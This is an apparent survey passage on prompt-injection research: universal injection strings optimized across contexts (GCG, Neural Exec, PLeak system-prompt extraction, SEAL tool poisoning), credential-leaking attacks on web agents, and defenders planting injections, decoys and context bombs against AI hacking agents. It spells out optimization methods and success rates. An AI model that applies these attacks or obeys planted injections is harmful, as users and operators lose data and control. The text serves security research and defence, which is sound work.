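Hofer and colleagues argue that the meaning of an injection matters more than precise optimization of its tokens. Their main evidence is that TAP beat GCG overall and its performance dropped less on unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues' coding experiments support this view. Averaging their results over all five models and packages gives an import rate of 7.1% for GCG, 44.9% for TAP and 79.3% for PackHallu. A handwritten injection reached 15.0%, beating GCG even though GCG had the victim model's weights and optimized a separate string for each package. Wang and colleagues found that GCG's tokens attracted the model's attention but formed no meaningful instruction. However, they ran GCG for only 200 rounds, compared with 500 in the original experiments.

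These comparisons change the search method as well as the style of text, and TAP's results depend heavily on the model that writes the attacks. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as TAP's attacker, universal TAP's ASR on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below universal GCG's 24.1%. The ASR of single-task TAP fell only from 44.6% to 36.6%. The weaker model could still write a readable injection for one task but was much worse at writing one that worked across many. Readability alone therefore doesn't make an attack general. The GCG strings in this study also surrounded a readable instruction, and universal GCG did at least as well as TAP in the workspace suite.

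*Learning to Inject* offers some evidence that nonsensical suffixes can carry over too. It trained a small model to write suffixes for injections and found a family that repeats a liturgical word among unrelated tokens. The best one succeeded on 70 (7.4%) of AgentDojo's 949 pairs of user and injection tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and on 53 with GPT-4o-mini, but on only two with GPT-5-nano.

It is unclear how much the nonsense suffixes contributed, because each one followed a readable injection that the paper describes in two different ways. If the injection was a plain instruction, which alone worked 0.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the suffix helped considerably. If it was AgentDojo's longer message, which is written to look as if it came from the user and alone worked 23.6% of the time, the combination worked less often than the message alone.

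The same paper took suffixes trained on banking tasks and tested them on eight pairs from all four suites. They succeeded 10.0% of the time on GPT-5-nano, the model used in training, but did much better on some other models, reaching 48.3% on GPT-4o-mini and 55.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A new context on a resistant model was therefore harder for them than a switch to a less resistant model.

Readable attacks by a capable writer have transferred better to new tasks, but this advantage may shrink as models improve. On Qwen3-4B, many of TAP's successful injections claimed authority, for example by posing as a system override, which can work whatever the agent is doing. GPT-5 tended to ignore such claims. The injections that succeeded on it looked like a natural part of the document or presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. To write these, an attacker needs to know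 what the agent is reading and what it is trying to do.

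## Can an attack be optimized for contexts its author has not seen?

An attacker who doesn't know the context can invent many plausible ones and search for a string that works across them. Instead of minimizing the loss in one context, the search program minimizes the average loss over a sample of n contexts:

L(s) = −(1/n) Σ log P_θ(y_i* | C(x_i, s))

Here, s is the attack string, x_i is the rest of the input in the i-th context, and y_i* is the target output there. The attacker then tests the finished string in held-out contexts to check whether the search overfitted to the n contexts it used.

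An invented example shows why averaging over contexts helps. Suppose one string succeeds 95% of the time in its original context and 5% of the time in each of nine others, while a second string succeeds 50% of the time in all ten. If the target is equally likely to use any of the ten, the first string's overall chance of success is (95 + 9 × 5)/10 = 14%, compared with 50% for the second. An ordinary search would still select the first string because it scores strings only in the original context.

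However, a low average loss doesn't guarantee a high average success rate. Raising the target's probability from one in a million to one in 100,000 lowers a context's loss by 2.3, although the attack will still fail there. Raising it from 50% to 90% in another context lowers the loss by only 0.6. The search can therefore favour tiny gains in probability where the attack will still fail over larger gains that would make it succeed more often.

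Hofer and colleagues applied this principle to agent tasks with their universal GCG attacks on AgentDojo, but researchers had already used it against simpler applications.

### Neural Exec

*Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) introduced a way to search for strings that make a model follow an injected instruction regardless of the surrounding prompt. The attacker has the model's weights and controls a resource such as a web page, but doesn't know what task the application will perform on the page or how the application's prompt template will include the page's text. The attack string has 15 tokens before the injected instruction and 5 after it. The target output is what the model would write if given the instruction alone.

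To create contexts, the researchers wrote a generator that combines a type of prompt, a task, a system prompt and some ordinary text. It can produce about a million combinations, including requests to translate a passage, document some code or answer a question from several retrieved documents. The injected instructions came from a public collection of about 50,000. The search works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of prompts and instructions.
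2. Put the current string around each instruction, and insert the result at a random point in the ordinary text.
3. Use the gradients over the whole batch to propose token swaps, as in GCG.
4. Keep the version with the lowest loss over the batch.
5. Repeat with a new batch until the average loss on 100 separate validation prompts stops falling, usually after 150 to 250 rounds.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the strings on 100 new pairs of prompts and instructions. The average success rate was 91% across four open models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenChat-3.5. On each model, the optimized string was at least twice as effective as the best of 12 handwritten ones. An attack counted as a success if the model carried out the injected instruction, even if it also completed the original task.

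None of the 100 test prompts was used in the search, but the same generator produced both sets. The 91% success rate therefore applies to new combinations of the kinds of parts used in the search, and it could be much lower in a scaffold built by someone else.

The researchers did try one such scaffold, HuggingChat, a public chat service with web search. They planted a harmless instruction on a team member's home page and asked the service who he was. The model followed the instruction and tried to convince the user that the team member did not exist. The same text worked on the service's other chat models. This shows that the attack can transfer to a real application, but one demonstration can't establish a success rate, and the researchers had written the surrounding text to match their own question.

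The strings for Mistral and Mixtral contained close imitations of the tag that opens an instruction in these models' chat template, although the search had excluded the exact tag. The generator varied the words of the prompt but apparently kept each model's usual template, so a string that relies on imitating that template may well lose some of its effect under another.

### Reaching the model through document retrieval

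Many applications split documents into chunks and use an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to find the chunks closest to the user's question. Only those chunks enter the language model's prompt, so an attack can fail because the software cuts the attack string in two or leaves it out.

Pasquini and colleagues designed the search to find attacks that would still work after this preprocessing. They excluded line breaks, where such software often splits text, and placed the attack within ordinary text on a topic the user might ask about. They also penalized candidate strings that changed the embedding of that text. The penalty helped most when the chunks were small or the application retrieved only a few.

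With chunks of 500 characters, the complete attack reached the model's input about 80% of the time, whether or not the model then obeyed it. If delivery and obedience were independent, the overall success rate would be about 0.80 × 0.91, or 73%. The test also assumed that the attacker had guessed the topic, because the user's question was always about the passage containing the attack.

### How varied the sample has to be

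*PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) measured how the choice of sample prompts affects an attack that makes an application reveal its hidden system prompt. The attacker collects system prompts, called shadow prompts, and optimizes a string that makes a model repeat each of them. The search starts with the first few tokens of every prompt and gradually extends the target to the full text.

On Llama-2-7B, with system prompts that assign the model a role, increasing the number of shadow prompts from two to eight raised the share of prompts recovered exactly from 40.1% to 72.8%. The main experiment used 16 and also reached 72.8%, so further examples of the same kind may add little.

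The results depended heavily on the kind of system prompt in the sample. Hui and colleagues tested strings optimized on one collection of system prompts against the other collections. The table shows the share of system prompts that the strings recovered in full, including cases where the output also contained extra text.

| Strings optimized on | Tested on financial prompts | Film review prompts | Role prompts | SQuAD2 questions | SIQA questions |
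|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial prompts | – | 99.3% | 99.6% | 90.5% | 97.2% |
| Film review prompts | 99.5% | – | 99.2% | 88.6% | 98.7% |
| Role prompts | 75.8% | 52.9% | – | 72.5% | 99.4% |
| SQuAD2 questions | 38.9% | 24.1% | 99.6% | – | 95.8% |
| SIQA questions | 43.2% | 23.3% | 98.2% | 72.5% | – |

The financial and film review prompts contain an instruction followed by worked examples, while the others contain only an instruction. Strings optimized on prompts with examples worked almost everywhere, but strings optimized on plain instructions often failed when the target included examples. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the SQuAD2 prompts, which have no examples, were on average more than three times as long as the film review prompts. An attacker seems to do better by optimizing on the more complicated structures a target might have than by collecting many similar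 prompts.

Other unfamiliar features also reduced success. The recovery rate on SIQA was 48.5% when the application put its system prompt in quotation marks, which the search had not included, and 90.6% when it instead added an instruction to ignore attempts to leak the prompt. Strings optimized on English prompts exactly recovered 57.4% of Chinese prompts and 48.9% of German ones. The main result for English prompts with the same model and dataset was 75.5%, although Hui and colleagues describe the Chinese and German results as on par with English.

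They then attacked 50 real applications on Poe, a platform where developers publish chatbots. They had optimized the strings using Llama-2-7B and role prompts, but the applications could run on other models. One string recovered 42% of the system prompts exactly, and combining the replies to four strings raised this to 68%. The best handwritten attack recovered 20%.

This is probably the strongest evidence that a string can work in contexts that strangers wrote. But the task is easier than most jailbreaks, because the text the model has to produce is already in its input. Hui and colleagues also had the applications alter the leaked text so that filters would not recognize it. They credit this with a gain of about 50 percentage points on a looser measure of success, so the optimized tokens alone would have done much worse.

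### New goals and new pages for a web agent

*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) used the same averaged loss against an agent that operates a browser. The agent combined Llama-3.1-8B with BrowserGym, an open-source framework. BrowserGym converts each page into an accessibility tree, a simplified text version of the page, and puts it in the prompt with the user's goal and a list of possible actions. The attack string is in the page, and its target output is one specific action, such as clicking an advertisement.

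For each of five real websites, the researchers optimized one string over 25 user goals and tested it on 200 goals. The lowest success rate on any site was 83%. Many failures involved goals with only one obvious action, such as clicking a named logo, which the model was already very likely to take. In other failures, the model began by explaining its reasoning, as the prompt template suggested, and never produced the target action.

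The attack worked less reliably on new web pages. Johnson and colleagues optimized a string over eight login pages to make the agent send the user's name and password to an outsider. The agent leaked both on seven of those pages but on only three of 11 new ones. It leaked at least one of the two on six of the new pages. The samples are small, but if the two groups of pages were equally vulnerable, a gap in full leaks this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

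The string therefore transferred much better to new requests on familiar pages than to new pages. The new pages also reached the model through BrowserGym's template, so this experiment doesn't show whether the string would work in another framework.

### SEAL and gradients that disagree

An agent's context also changes during a task. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem for tool poisoning, in which an attacker supplies a malicious tool with a plausible description. One of the tools is described as repairing corrupted text. The attacker plants a corrupted-looking string in material the agent will retrieve, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls the tool.

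A handwritten version of this attack worked less often as the task went on. The researchers suspected that the model's reasoning left out the supposed corruption. When they inserted a short phrase about the corruption at the start of the reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of calling the tool rose from zero to about 90% across the rounds. Irrelevant phrases in the same style did not reliably help. SEAL therefore optimizes the string to make the model write the relevant phrase itself.

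SEAL starts its search from five practice tasks that resemble the expected task. Each practice task has several rounds, and each round provides a different context. SEAL first finds a separate string for each context, then merges the strings into one.

Merging is difficult because a token that helps in one context can hurt in another. Suppose that replacing a token would lower the loss in one context and raise it by the same amount in a second. The average gradient is then close to zero, even though the token matters in both. Zhou and colleagues express this with a bound on how much the loss in context j can rise when a shared token replaces the one in that context's own string:

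ΔL_j ≤ ⟨ū, d_j⟩ + ‖u_j − ū‖ ‖d_j‖ + (β/2)‖d_j‖²

u_j is the gradient in context j, and ū is the average gradient over all contexts. The vector d_j runs from the old token's embedding to the new one's, and β limits how quickly the gradient can change. The three terms are the change that the average gradient predicts, a penalty for disagreement between contexts, and a penalty for moving far from the old token.

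SEAL uses this bound to guide the merging. It starts with the string that has the best average score and works first on the positions where the gradients agree most. At each position, it tries only the tokens closest to the average of the separate strings' tokens, and accepts a replacement only if it raises the average score over all contexts.

The bound assumes that the loss changes smoothly between two tokens, which may not hold for a jump from one word to another, so it is more a motivation for the method than a guarantee. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, SEAL succeeded in 39 of 52 cases when it ordered positions by agreement and in 29 when it worked from left to right. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, because SEAL's setting of two tokens per position was the best of five on the same scenarios.

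Merging itself made a clearer difference. The strings from the first stage never worked in the Google Maps scenario, the Reddit scenario or one of the Wikipedia scenarios, while the merged strings succeeded 33%, 67% and 100% of the time, respectively. However, Zhou and colleagues do not report a comparison with the simpler method of minimizing the average loss from the start, so it is unclear whether finding separate strings first helps.

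The optimized string also matters less on some models. Based on the results for each scenario, the handwritten attack succeeded in about 8% of cases on Qwen2.5-7B and 73% on Llama-3.1-8B, while SEAL succeeded in 75% and 90%. On the Llama model, a readable tool description accounted for most of the attack's success.

### SEAL on unfamiliar tasks and larger toolsets

Zhou and colleagues tested the finished strings on three new tasks in each of three scenarios. They also tested a second version of SEAL, in which the tool claims to resolve contradictions and the string is in the tool's description. The search did not use the original tasks in the table either, but the practice tasks were modelled on them. The figures for new tasks are averages over the three tasks.

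| Scenario | Corrupted text, original task | Corrupted text, new tasks | Contradiction, original task | Contradiction, new tasks | Handwritten attack, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia research | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 94.4% | 11.1% |
| Conference search | 88.9% | 59.3% | 77.8% | 59.3% | 18.5% |
| Film recommendations | 100% | 71.4% | 100% | 47.6% | 14.3% |

Both versions kept a large advantage over the handwritten attack, although their success rates usually fell. The new tasks still came from the same family as the practice tasks and used the same kind of tools.

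Adding tools to the scaffold had a greater effect. A string that Zhou and colleagues optimized with three tools present succeeded 66.7% of the time with four or five tools, 33.3% with eight, and never with 20. When they repeated the search with 20 tools present, the success rate with 20 tools rose to 66.7%. Each rate is based on only six cases, but the pattern suggests that an effective string for the larger toolset existed and that the original search missed it because it optimized for only three tools.

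An average can also hide contexts in which a string never works. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked at the weakest round in each of five scenarios, running the attack 20 times per round with slight randomness in the model's replies. In those rounds, SEAL still succeeded 65% to 80% of the time. This measure may be more useful than the average to an attacker who has only one attempt and can't choose when to make it.

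### Cost and the existence of a common solution

Averaging over contexts makes the search take more compute. With 25 contexts, GCG's usual 512 model runs per round become 12,800. Neural Exec limits the increase by using a small random batch each time. SEAL took between two and five hours per scenario on a single A100 graphics processor, which most attackers could afford. However, the models were small, and the compute needed rises with model size and input length.

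More computation won't help if no string of the permitted length works in all the contexts. Allowing a longer string gives the search more candidates to try. When Hui and colleagues lengthened the string from 8 to 10 tokens on OPT, an older open model, exact recovery of SQuAD2 prompts rose from 42.9% to 90.2%. Going from 16 to 18 tokens didn't help further.

There may also be many effective strings. Pasquini and colleagues ran their search on Mistral-7B from two random starting points and got two equally effective strings that shared only 5% of their tokens. This is encouraging for an attacker facing prompts like those in the generator, but it provides little evidence about whether one string could also cover different templates, languages and agent frameworks, since none of these experiments averaged over all of them.

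### Filters and rewritten text

A string optimized over many contexts is useless if the software removes it before it reaches the model. Zhou and colleagues tried a filter that rejects improbable text, but it missed about 79% of the successful SEAL attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, partly because the search was designed to penalize improbable strings. Another detector, which missed every attack, tells the model to repeat a set phrase and ignore the text that follows, then flags the text if the model fails to repeat the phrase.

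These results are less useful to an attacker who can't find out which filters the target uses, because robustness to one kind of preprocessing doesn't imply robustness to another. RSAC, a cybersecurity organization, believes Apple's on-device model sits behind input and output filters. To attack the model, RSAC had to combine a Neural Exec string with a separate Unicode technique.

Summaries may be a bigger obstacle, because many agents shorten old messages and tool results to save space, and a summary is unlikely to preserve 20 unusual tokens exactly. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize tool results in their experiments, but it is unclear whether the attack string had to pass through this step.

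The software can also block the action after the model has followed the string. Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Imprompter*, used automatic optimization to find prompts that make agents misuse their tools. One target was Mistral's assistant Le Chat, where the attack sent out private details in the address of an image. Willison (2024) reports in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* that Mistral fixed this by restricting images in the chat window, so the attack could no longer send data this way, whatever the model wrote.

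## Have defenders disrupted AI agents whose scaffold they could not see?

When an AI agent attacks a company's servers, the company usually doesn't know which model it is facing. It can't see the agent's system prompt, tools or history either, because these are on the attacker's computer. But the agent has to read what the servers send back, and the company controls that text. Since 2024, security researchers have planted prompt injections in such text for attacking agents to read. Their experiments are the closest real test of whether text can disrupt an agent whose scaffold the writer has never seen.

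### How Mantis works

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, built a system called Mantis, which runs fake services, or decoys, next to a machine's real ones. They assume a defender who doesn't know the attacker's model, strategy or goal, or even which of the real services is vulnerable. Mantis works as follows:

1. A decoy offers an easy way in, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins or a web login page with an obvious database flaw. Weaknesses like these are common in public hacking exercises, so models have probably read a lot about them.
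2. Mantis waits until the visitor has broken into the decoy. This confirms that the visitor is hostile, and Pasquini and colleagues found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress.
3. Mantis adds an injection to the decoy's next reply, formatted so that a person reading the reply on a screen won't see it.

The defender uses the injection for one of two purposes. The first is to stall the agent in a "tarpit", a fake file system that creates new folders whenever the agent opens one. The agent keeps searching for a file that doesn't exist, while long folder listings fill its context and raise the attacker's costs. The second is to get the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

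Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three agent frameworks: PentestGPT, AutoPenAgent and HackingBuddyGPT. They ran the first two with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the third with GPT-4o only. The targets were three training machines rated "very easy", each with a hidden piece of text, called a flag, for the agent to find. They ran each setup ten times and gave the agent up to 30 rounds. The defender won only if the agent failed to find the flag and fell for the sabotage, either by handing over its machine or by staying in the tarpit until the rounds ran out.

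With Mantis, the defender won about 95% of the runs, and the attacker won fewer than 3%. Without it, the agents found the flag in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the setup. Using easy machines made this a demanding test of Mantis, because the agents would normally have succeeded. On two harder machines, the best agent failed every time even without a defence, so failures there would have shown little about Mantis.

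Most of Mantis's failures happened because the injection never reached the model. An agent that made mistakes while attacking the fake login page sometimes gave up and moved on to a real service. The file server was easier to break into and worked better as a decoy.

### Why the injections were written by hand

Pasquini and colleagues chose plain sentences over optimized strings because they could not know the attacker's model. Optimizing a string requires a model to optimize against, and GCG strings rarely transfer to other model families. They also kept the sentences short because some file-transfer programs are designed to receive only short messages from a server.

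Mantis uses sentences that fit the agent's goal, congratulating the agent on its progress and presenting the defender's instruction as the last step of the break-in. This worked better than the older method of telling a model to ignore its previous instructions. Mantis picks the wording at random from a handwritten pool so that attackers can't easily filter it out. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a defender who had identified the model could use Neural Exec to optimize a string for it. They did not test this, so the experiment doesn't show whether handwritten text works better than optimized text here.

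The defender did know what the agent was trying to do, and Hofer and colleagues' successful injections on GPT-5 relied on the same kind of knowledge. Someone writing an injection usually has to guess the agent's aim, but an agent that has just broken into a decoy has made its aim obvious. Mantis's success may depend more on this knowledge than on any general ability of text to work in unseen scaffolds.

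### What three frameworks can show

The three frameworks handle the agent's history differently. PentestGPT puts the results of recent actions back into the prompt, AutoPenAgent summarizes them, and HackingBuddyGPT cuts off text above a set length. Mantis worked about equally well on all three, which is evidence that one handwritten text can work across scaffolds. However, the tarpit cost the attacker most with PentestGPT, because its prompts repeated the long folder listings.

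But three frameworks is a small sample. A method that worked on only half of all frameworks would still work on three randomly chosen ones one time in eight. Pasquini and colleagues tested the only three public frameworks they could find, not a random sample, and all three gave the model a similar Linux machine and a similar loop of planning, acting and reading the result. The researchers also extended two of the frameworks, so that PentestGPT could act without a human operator and HackingBuddyGPT could carry out a complete attack. They do not say which agents they used to develop the wording, so we can't tell whether any of the three was held out.

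In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tested a honeypot against eight agent frameworks. It displays a message saying that visitors need an API key, the password a program uses to pay for access to a model, to get the agent to send its own. The honeypot captured a key in 9 of 48 runs (18.8%), all in CAI and PentestAgent. With the same two DeepSeek models, it succeeded in 9 of 12 runs in those frameworks and in none of 18 runs in three others. Testing only CAI and PentestAgent would have given a success rate of 75%.

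Strix, one of the frameworks that resisted, runs the agent's tools in a sandbox that can't reach the key, so the agent could not have revealed it even if the honeypot had fooled the model. The other three resistant frameworks ran Claude models, which identified the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Wang and colleagues conclude that resistance depends on both the model and the scaffold. Each combination had only three runs, but the gap between frameworks using the same models is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

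### Plain injections against newer models

Mantis's models date from 2024, and developers have since trained models to resist injected instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found injections "generally unreliable" against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5. They planted a standard AgentDojo injection that asked attacking agents to name their model. They ran it 30 times with five models, and in half of the runs the injection addressed the agent by another model's name. No agent gave its real name.

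The injections also alerted the agents. The researchers set aside runs in which the agent had seen the word "trap" in the lab machine's name. In all 21 remaining runs, the agent identified the text as a prompt injection during the attack, and in 12 it went on to call the machine a honeypot or trap. One agent advised in its report that other agents be warned about the machine. A failed injection can reveal the decoy and leave the defender worse off than no injection would.

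This test used a stock injection, which the models' developers may well have trained against, and unlike Mantis's, its wording did not fit the agent's goal. The agents still sent 27 messages to the address it gave, but filled them with blanks, placeholders or the false name from the injection. The result is strong evidence that well-known injections don't work, but weaker evidence about new ones written for the situation.

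A larger test found the same weakness in a wider range of fixed tricks. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 13 tricks, including prompt injections, misleading files and fake credentials, in copies of 15 real web applications with known vulnerabilities. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, attacked each application three times. At least one attack succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairs of model and application, the same number as with no defence.

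Wang and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out why. The agents ignored six of the tricks, including the injections, because they were unrelated to what the agents were trying at the time. They dropped five more after one or two quick checks. The last two failed because the agents already had a working attack on the real target.

One kind of planted text still works on recent models. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, puts a short text it calls a context bomb in a fake password or key to trigger the model's safety training, so that the agent refuses to continue. According to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026), the company ran 152 attacks with five models in a simulated Amazon cloud account. Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93% of runs without a context bomb and in no runs with one. Across all five models,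 the rate fell from 57% to 5%, according to The Indian Express' *What is context bombing*.

A context bomb can work without the agent obeying any injected command, so training a model to reject such commands may not protect the agent. It does require the model to have safety training, and Tracebit had not tested models with that training removed. Tracebit also has a commercial interest in the result. Townsend (2026) reports in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* that deceptive prompts leading agents to decoys reduced attack success by up to 91% and made a successful attack up to 23 times as expensive.

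### Deception without injected commands

Several systems from 2026 show the agent a false environment and let it pursue its own goal there, instead of telling it what to do. The idea builds on earlier work that combined both approaches. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a 2025 defence called Cloak, Honey, Trap, which used deceptive prompts and misleading files to make agents follow false leads and waste their budget.

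The table shows how often attackers compromised the real target. The rows are not directly comparable because the tasks and the number of attempts differ.

| Defence | Attacker | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fixed tricks | PentestGPT with four models | 29 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | PentestGPT with four models | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| AgentTrap | Eight frameworks, two models each | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
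| Gingerbread House | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Gingerbread House | ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Gingerbread House, new tasks | ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

AgentSnare builds its decoy while the agent explores it. If the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits what the agent seems to be looking for. A separate program checks the new file against everything the agent has already seen, then stores it so that later commands return consistent results. This addresses the main weaknesses of the fixed tricks, which were often irrelevant to the agent's plan or easy to disprove.

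The decoy received 49.9% of the agents' tool calls. After an agent first entered the decoy, 57.2% of the agent's later actions took place there. Of the agents' reports that they had completed the attack, 89.5% relied on evidence from the decoy. The real application remained open to attack throughout, so the defence worked by keeping the agents occupied and misleading them into reporting success.

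AgentSnare assumes nothing about the attacker's model or tools, but all 60 pairs used the same scaffold. Wang and colleagues also tested it against Rouxii, an agent designed to recognize honeypots, using GPT-5.4. Rouxii compromised three of the 15 applications without a defence and none with AgentSnare. Because Rouxii compromised so few even without a defence, the result is weak evidence of how AgentSnare would perform against a stronger attacker that expects deception.

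AgentTrap reduced attacks much less. It places fake pages beside the real application and shows stronger signs of a weakness as the agent shows more interest. Judging by the totals with and without it, AgentTrap prevented eight attacks. Six of them were in CAI and PentestAgent, the frameworks that also revealed their keys. The weaker DeepSeek model was easier to deceive than the stronger one.

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, describe a defense that depends less on keeping the agent fooled. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code and plans decoys and fake credentials. Once a visitor uses one of these, or attacks a part of the application marked as risky in the plan, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy. The agent then can't reach the real application through that connection, even if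 it realizes it has been redirected. In the first ARTEX experiment, redirection took a median of six requests and 27 seconds.

ARTEX, a framework that criminals and spies have used in real attacks, succeeded against the copy instead of the real target on 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. It also reported fake secrets as genuine in 30 of the 120 tasks across the two versions of the defence. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs, but the router still protected most of the targets from it.

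Roh and colleagues counted one run per task, and only 31 of ARTEX's 40 runs on the original tasks were valid. They did not compare their system with blocking the same visitors, which might have protected the application just as well. An attacker who changed identity between requests could start again as a new visitor.

Unlike these studies, *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compared deception with an ordinary fix. A small, 4-billion-parameter model stole records in all 20 attempts when the application leaked a real key. It failed in all 20 when Ghifiardi removed the leak, and in all 20 when a fake key replaced the real one. The fake key prevented no more thefts than removing the leak did, but it let the system identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of the 20 runs.

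### Striking back at the attacker's machine

Defenders can now also take control of an attacker's machine without injecting commands. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) assumed a defender with no prior knowledge of the attacker or the agent. They used a deceptive target to get agents to run the defender's code in the agents' own working environment. This worked almost every time, even with frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In ten of the 12 frameworks they examined, the defender could then reach the computer hosting the agent. This is much broader evidence about unfamiliar scaffolds than Mantis provided, though all 12 were popular open-source tools that shared many design flaws. A private scaffold with better isolation could be harder to break out of.

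A trap can also target one known framework. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports that six honeypots the security firm NebuSec built to target ARTEX ran the firm's code inside the agent's container in 33 of 36 lab runs. NebuSec had studied the scaffold, so the result is weaker evidence about scaffolds that defenders cannot see.

The main objection is that breaking into an attacker's computer, known as hacking back, may be illegal even in self-defence. The attacker may also have taken over the computer from an innocent person. In the Mantis paper, Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge the legal and ethical concerns and add that a careful attacker will run the agent in a sandbox, where a counterattack achieves little. *Say Shibboleth* also describes such methods as not generally applicable. AgentTrap's theft of API keys raises a similar problem, since a defender who used a stolen key would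 be entering someone else's account.

Passive measures largely avoid this objection because a tarpit, a decoy or an isolated copy stays on the defender's own systems, and the agent's operator can end the interaction by stopping the agent. In Mantis's tests, the tarpit failed slightly more often than the counterattack because it had to keep the agent occupied for many rounds, while the counterattack needed only one successful command.

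Passive traps can still harm legitimate users. In another of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate client's AI agent already had the correct key, but it used the fake one it found and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses the defender can easily reverse, such as a 15-minute block. Roh and colleagues' router never sends a visitor back to the real application, so a customer mistaken for an attacker would stay on the copy until someone intervened.

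## Can a defender find out which scaffold an AI is using?

Mantis disrupted attacking agents without identifying them. If a defender could work out which scaffold an agent uses, they could often get a copy and see how it presents text to a model. Attackers occasionally reveal their scaffold by accident. In one campaign, investigators at the security company Palo Alto Networks identified a DeepSeek model and a scaffold called Hermes Agent from logs and configuration files the attacker had left exposed.

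A defender usually sees only the requests that reach their own system and the commands the agent runs there. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues call this setting "blind and passive" and describe Shibboleth, a system they built to identify both the model and the scaffold under these conditions.

### Questioning the model directly

An earlier method, *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), sends eight questions to an application and uses a classifier to identify the model from its answers. Useful questions included who created the model and how to do something harmful. The second helped because models word their refusals differently. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time across 42 models. Accuracy averaged 81.2% for models that were left out of training and had only a sample of their answers added to the database afterwards.

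LLMmap identifies a model from its answers without relying on the name the model gives, which can be wrong. SOLAR-10.7B said it was GPT-3, probably because its training data included text from OpenAI's models. The researchers trained the classifier on answers given under many system prompts, so that it would learn to ignore the prompt's influence, and then tested it under new ones. A correct classification therefore identifies the model but gives no information about the system prompt.

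The method works less well through an agent scaffold. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested it on 24 recent models in three coding scaffolds, and it was 45% to 57% accurate. Their own method, LIDAR, reached 91% to 99%. LIDAR gives the agent small programming tasks and records how the agent checks its work, recovers from a failed test and handles a test that contradicts its instructions. But LIDAR needs reference data for each scaffold, and both methods assume that the investigator can give the agent instructions, which a defender under attack normally can't do.

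### Requiring a name

Shibboleth instead runs decoy services that offer something an attacker wants, such as passwords or keys, and require information in return. One decoy uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, and opens a session only after the agent fills in a field naming its model. The field looks like an ordinary technical requirement and contains no instruction addressed to an AI. Agents gave their model's real name in 14 of 15 runs across five models, none of which gave it in response to a standard prompt injection.

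Agents often give false names as well. In the main evaluation, 7,854 of 16,925 declared names did not match the model that sent them. Many were names of retired models, and others were placeholders. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the names of six older models before its own.

Pasquini and colleagues therefore listed common false names and took the first valid name that wasn't on the list. This rule identified the model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name. Two of the decoys also required the name of the scaffold, and the same approach identified it in 85% and 81% of runs.

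### Reading the writing style

Some agents never give a usable name, so two of the decoys also require the agent to write short documents, such as a risk assessment or a plan for undoing a change. Shibboleth counts the sequences of two to five characters in these texts, gives more weight to unusual ones, and averages the results into a list of numbers, f. It compares f with a template T_m for each known model m, built from earlier attacks by that model, and chooses

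m* = argmax cos(f − μ, T_m − μ)

Here μ is the average over all known examples. Subtracting it removes what the models' texts have in common, and the cosine measures how similar the remaining patterns are. A defender can add a new model by collecting a few of its texts, without retraining anything.

The table shows how often each method identified the right model out of 15. The combined method uses the declared name if there is a valid one and the writing style otherwise. For the last two columns, the researchers built the style classifier without data from one scaffold or one type of attack task, then tested it on the data they had left out.

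| Decoy and method | Familiar scaffolds and tasks | New scaffold | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server, name only | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| MCP server, style only | 45% | 41% | 36% |
| MCP server, combined | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Change desk, name only | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Change desk, style only | 54% | 51% | 54% |
| Change desk, combined | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so writing style does help identify the model, and it remains mostly as informative when the scaffold changes. But the combined accuracy of about 90% comes mainly from agents giving their names. It hardly falls for new scaffolds and tasks because the rule for names involves no training. The researchers also refined the decoys using five of the same 15 models, so accuracy on entirely new models could be lower.

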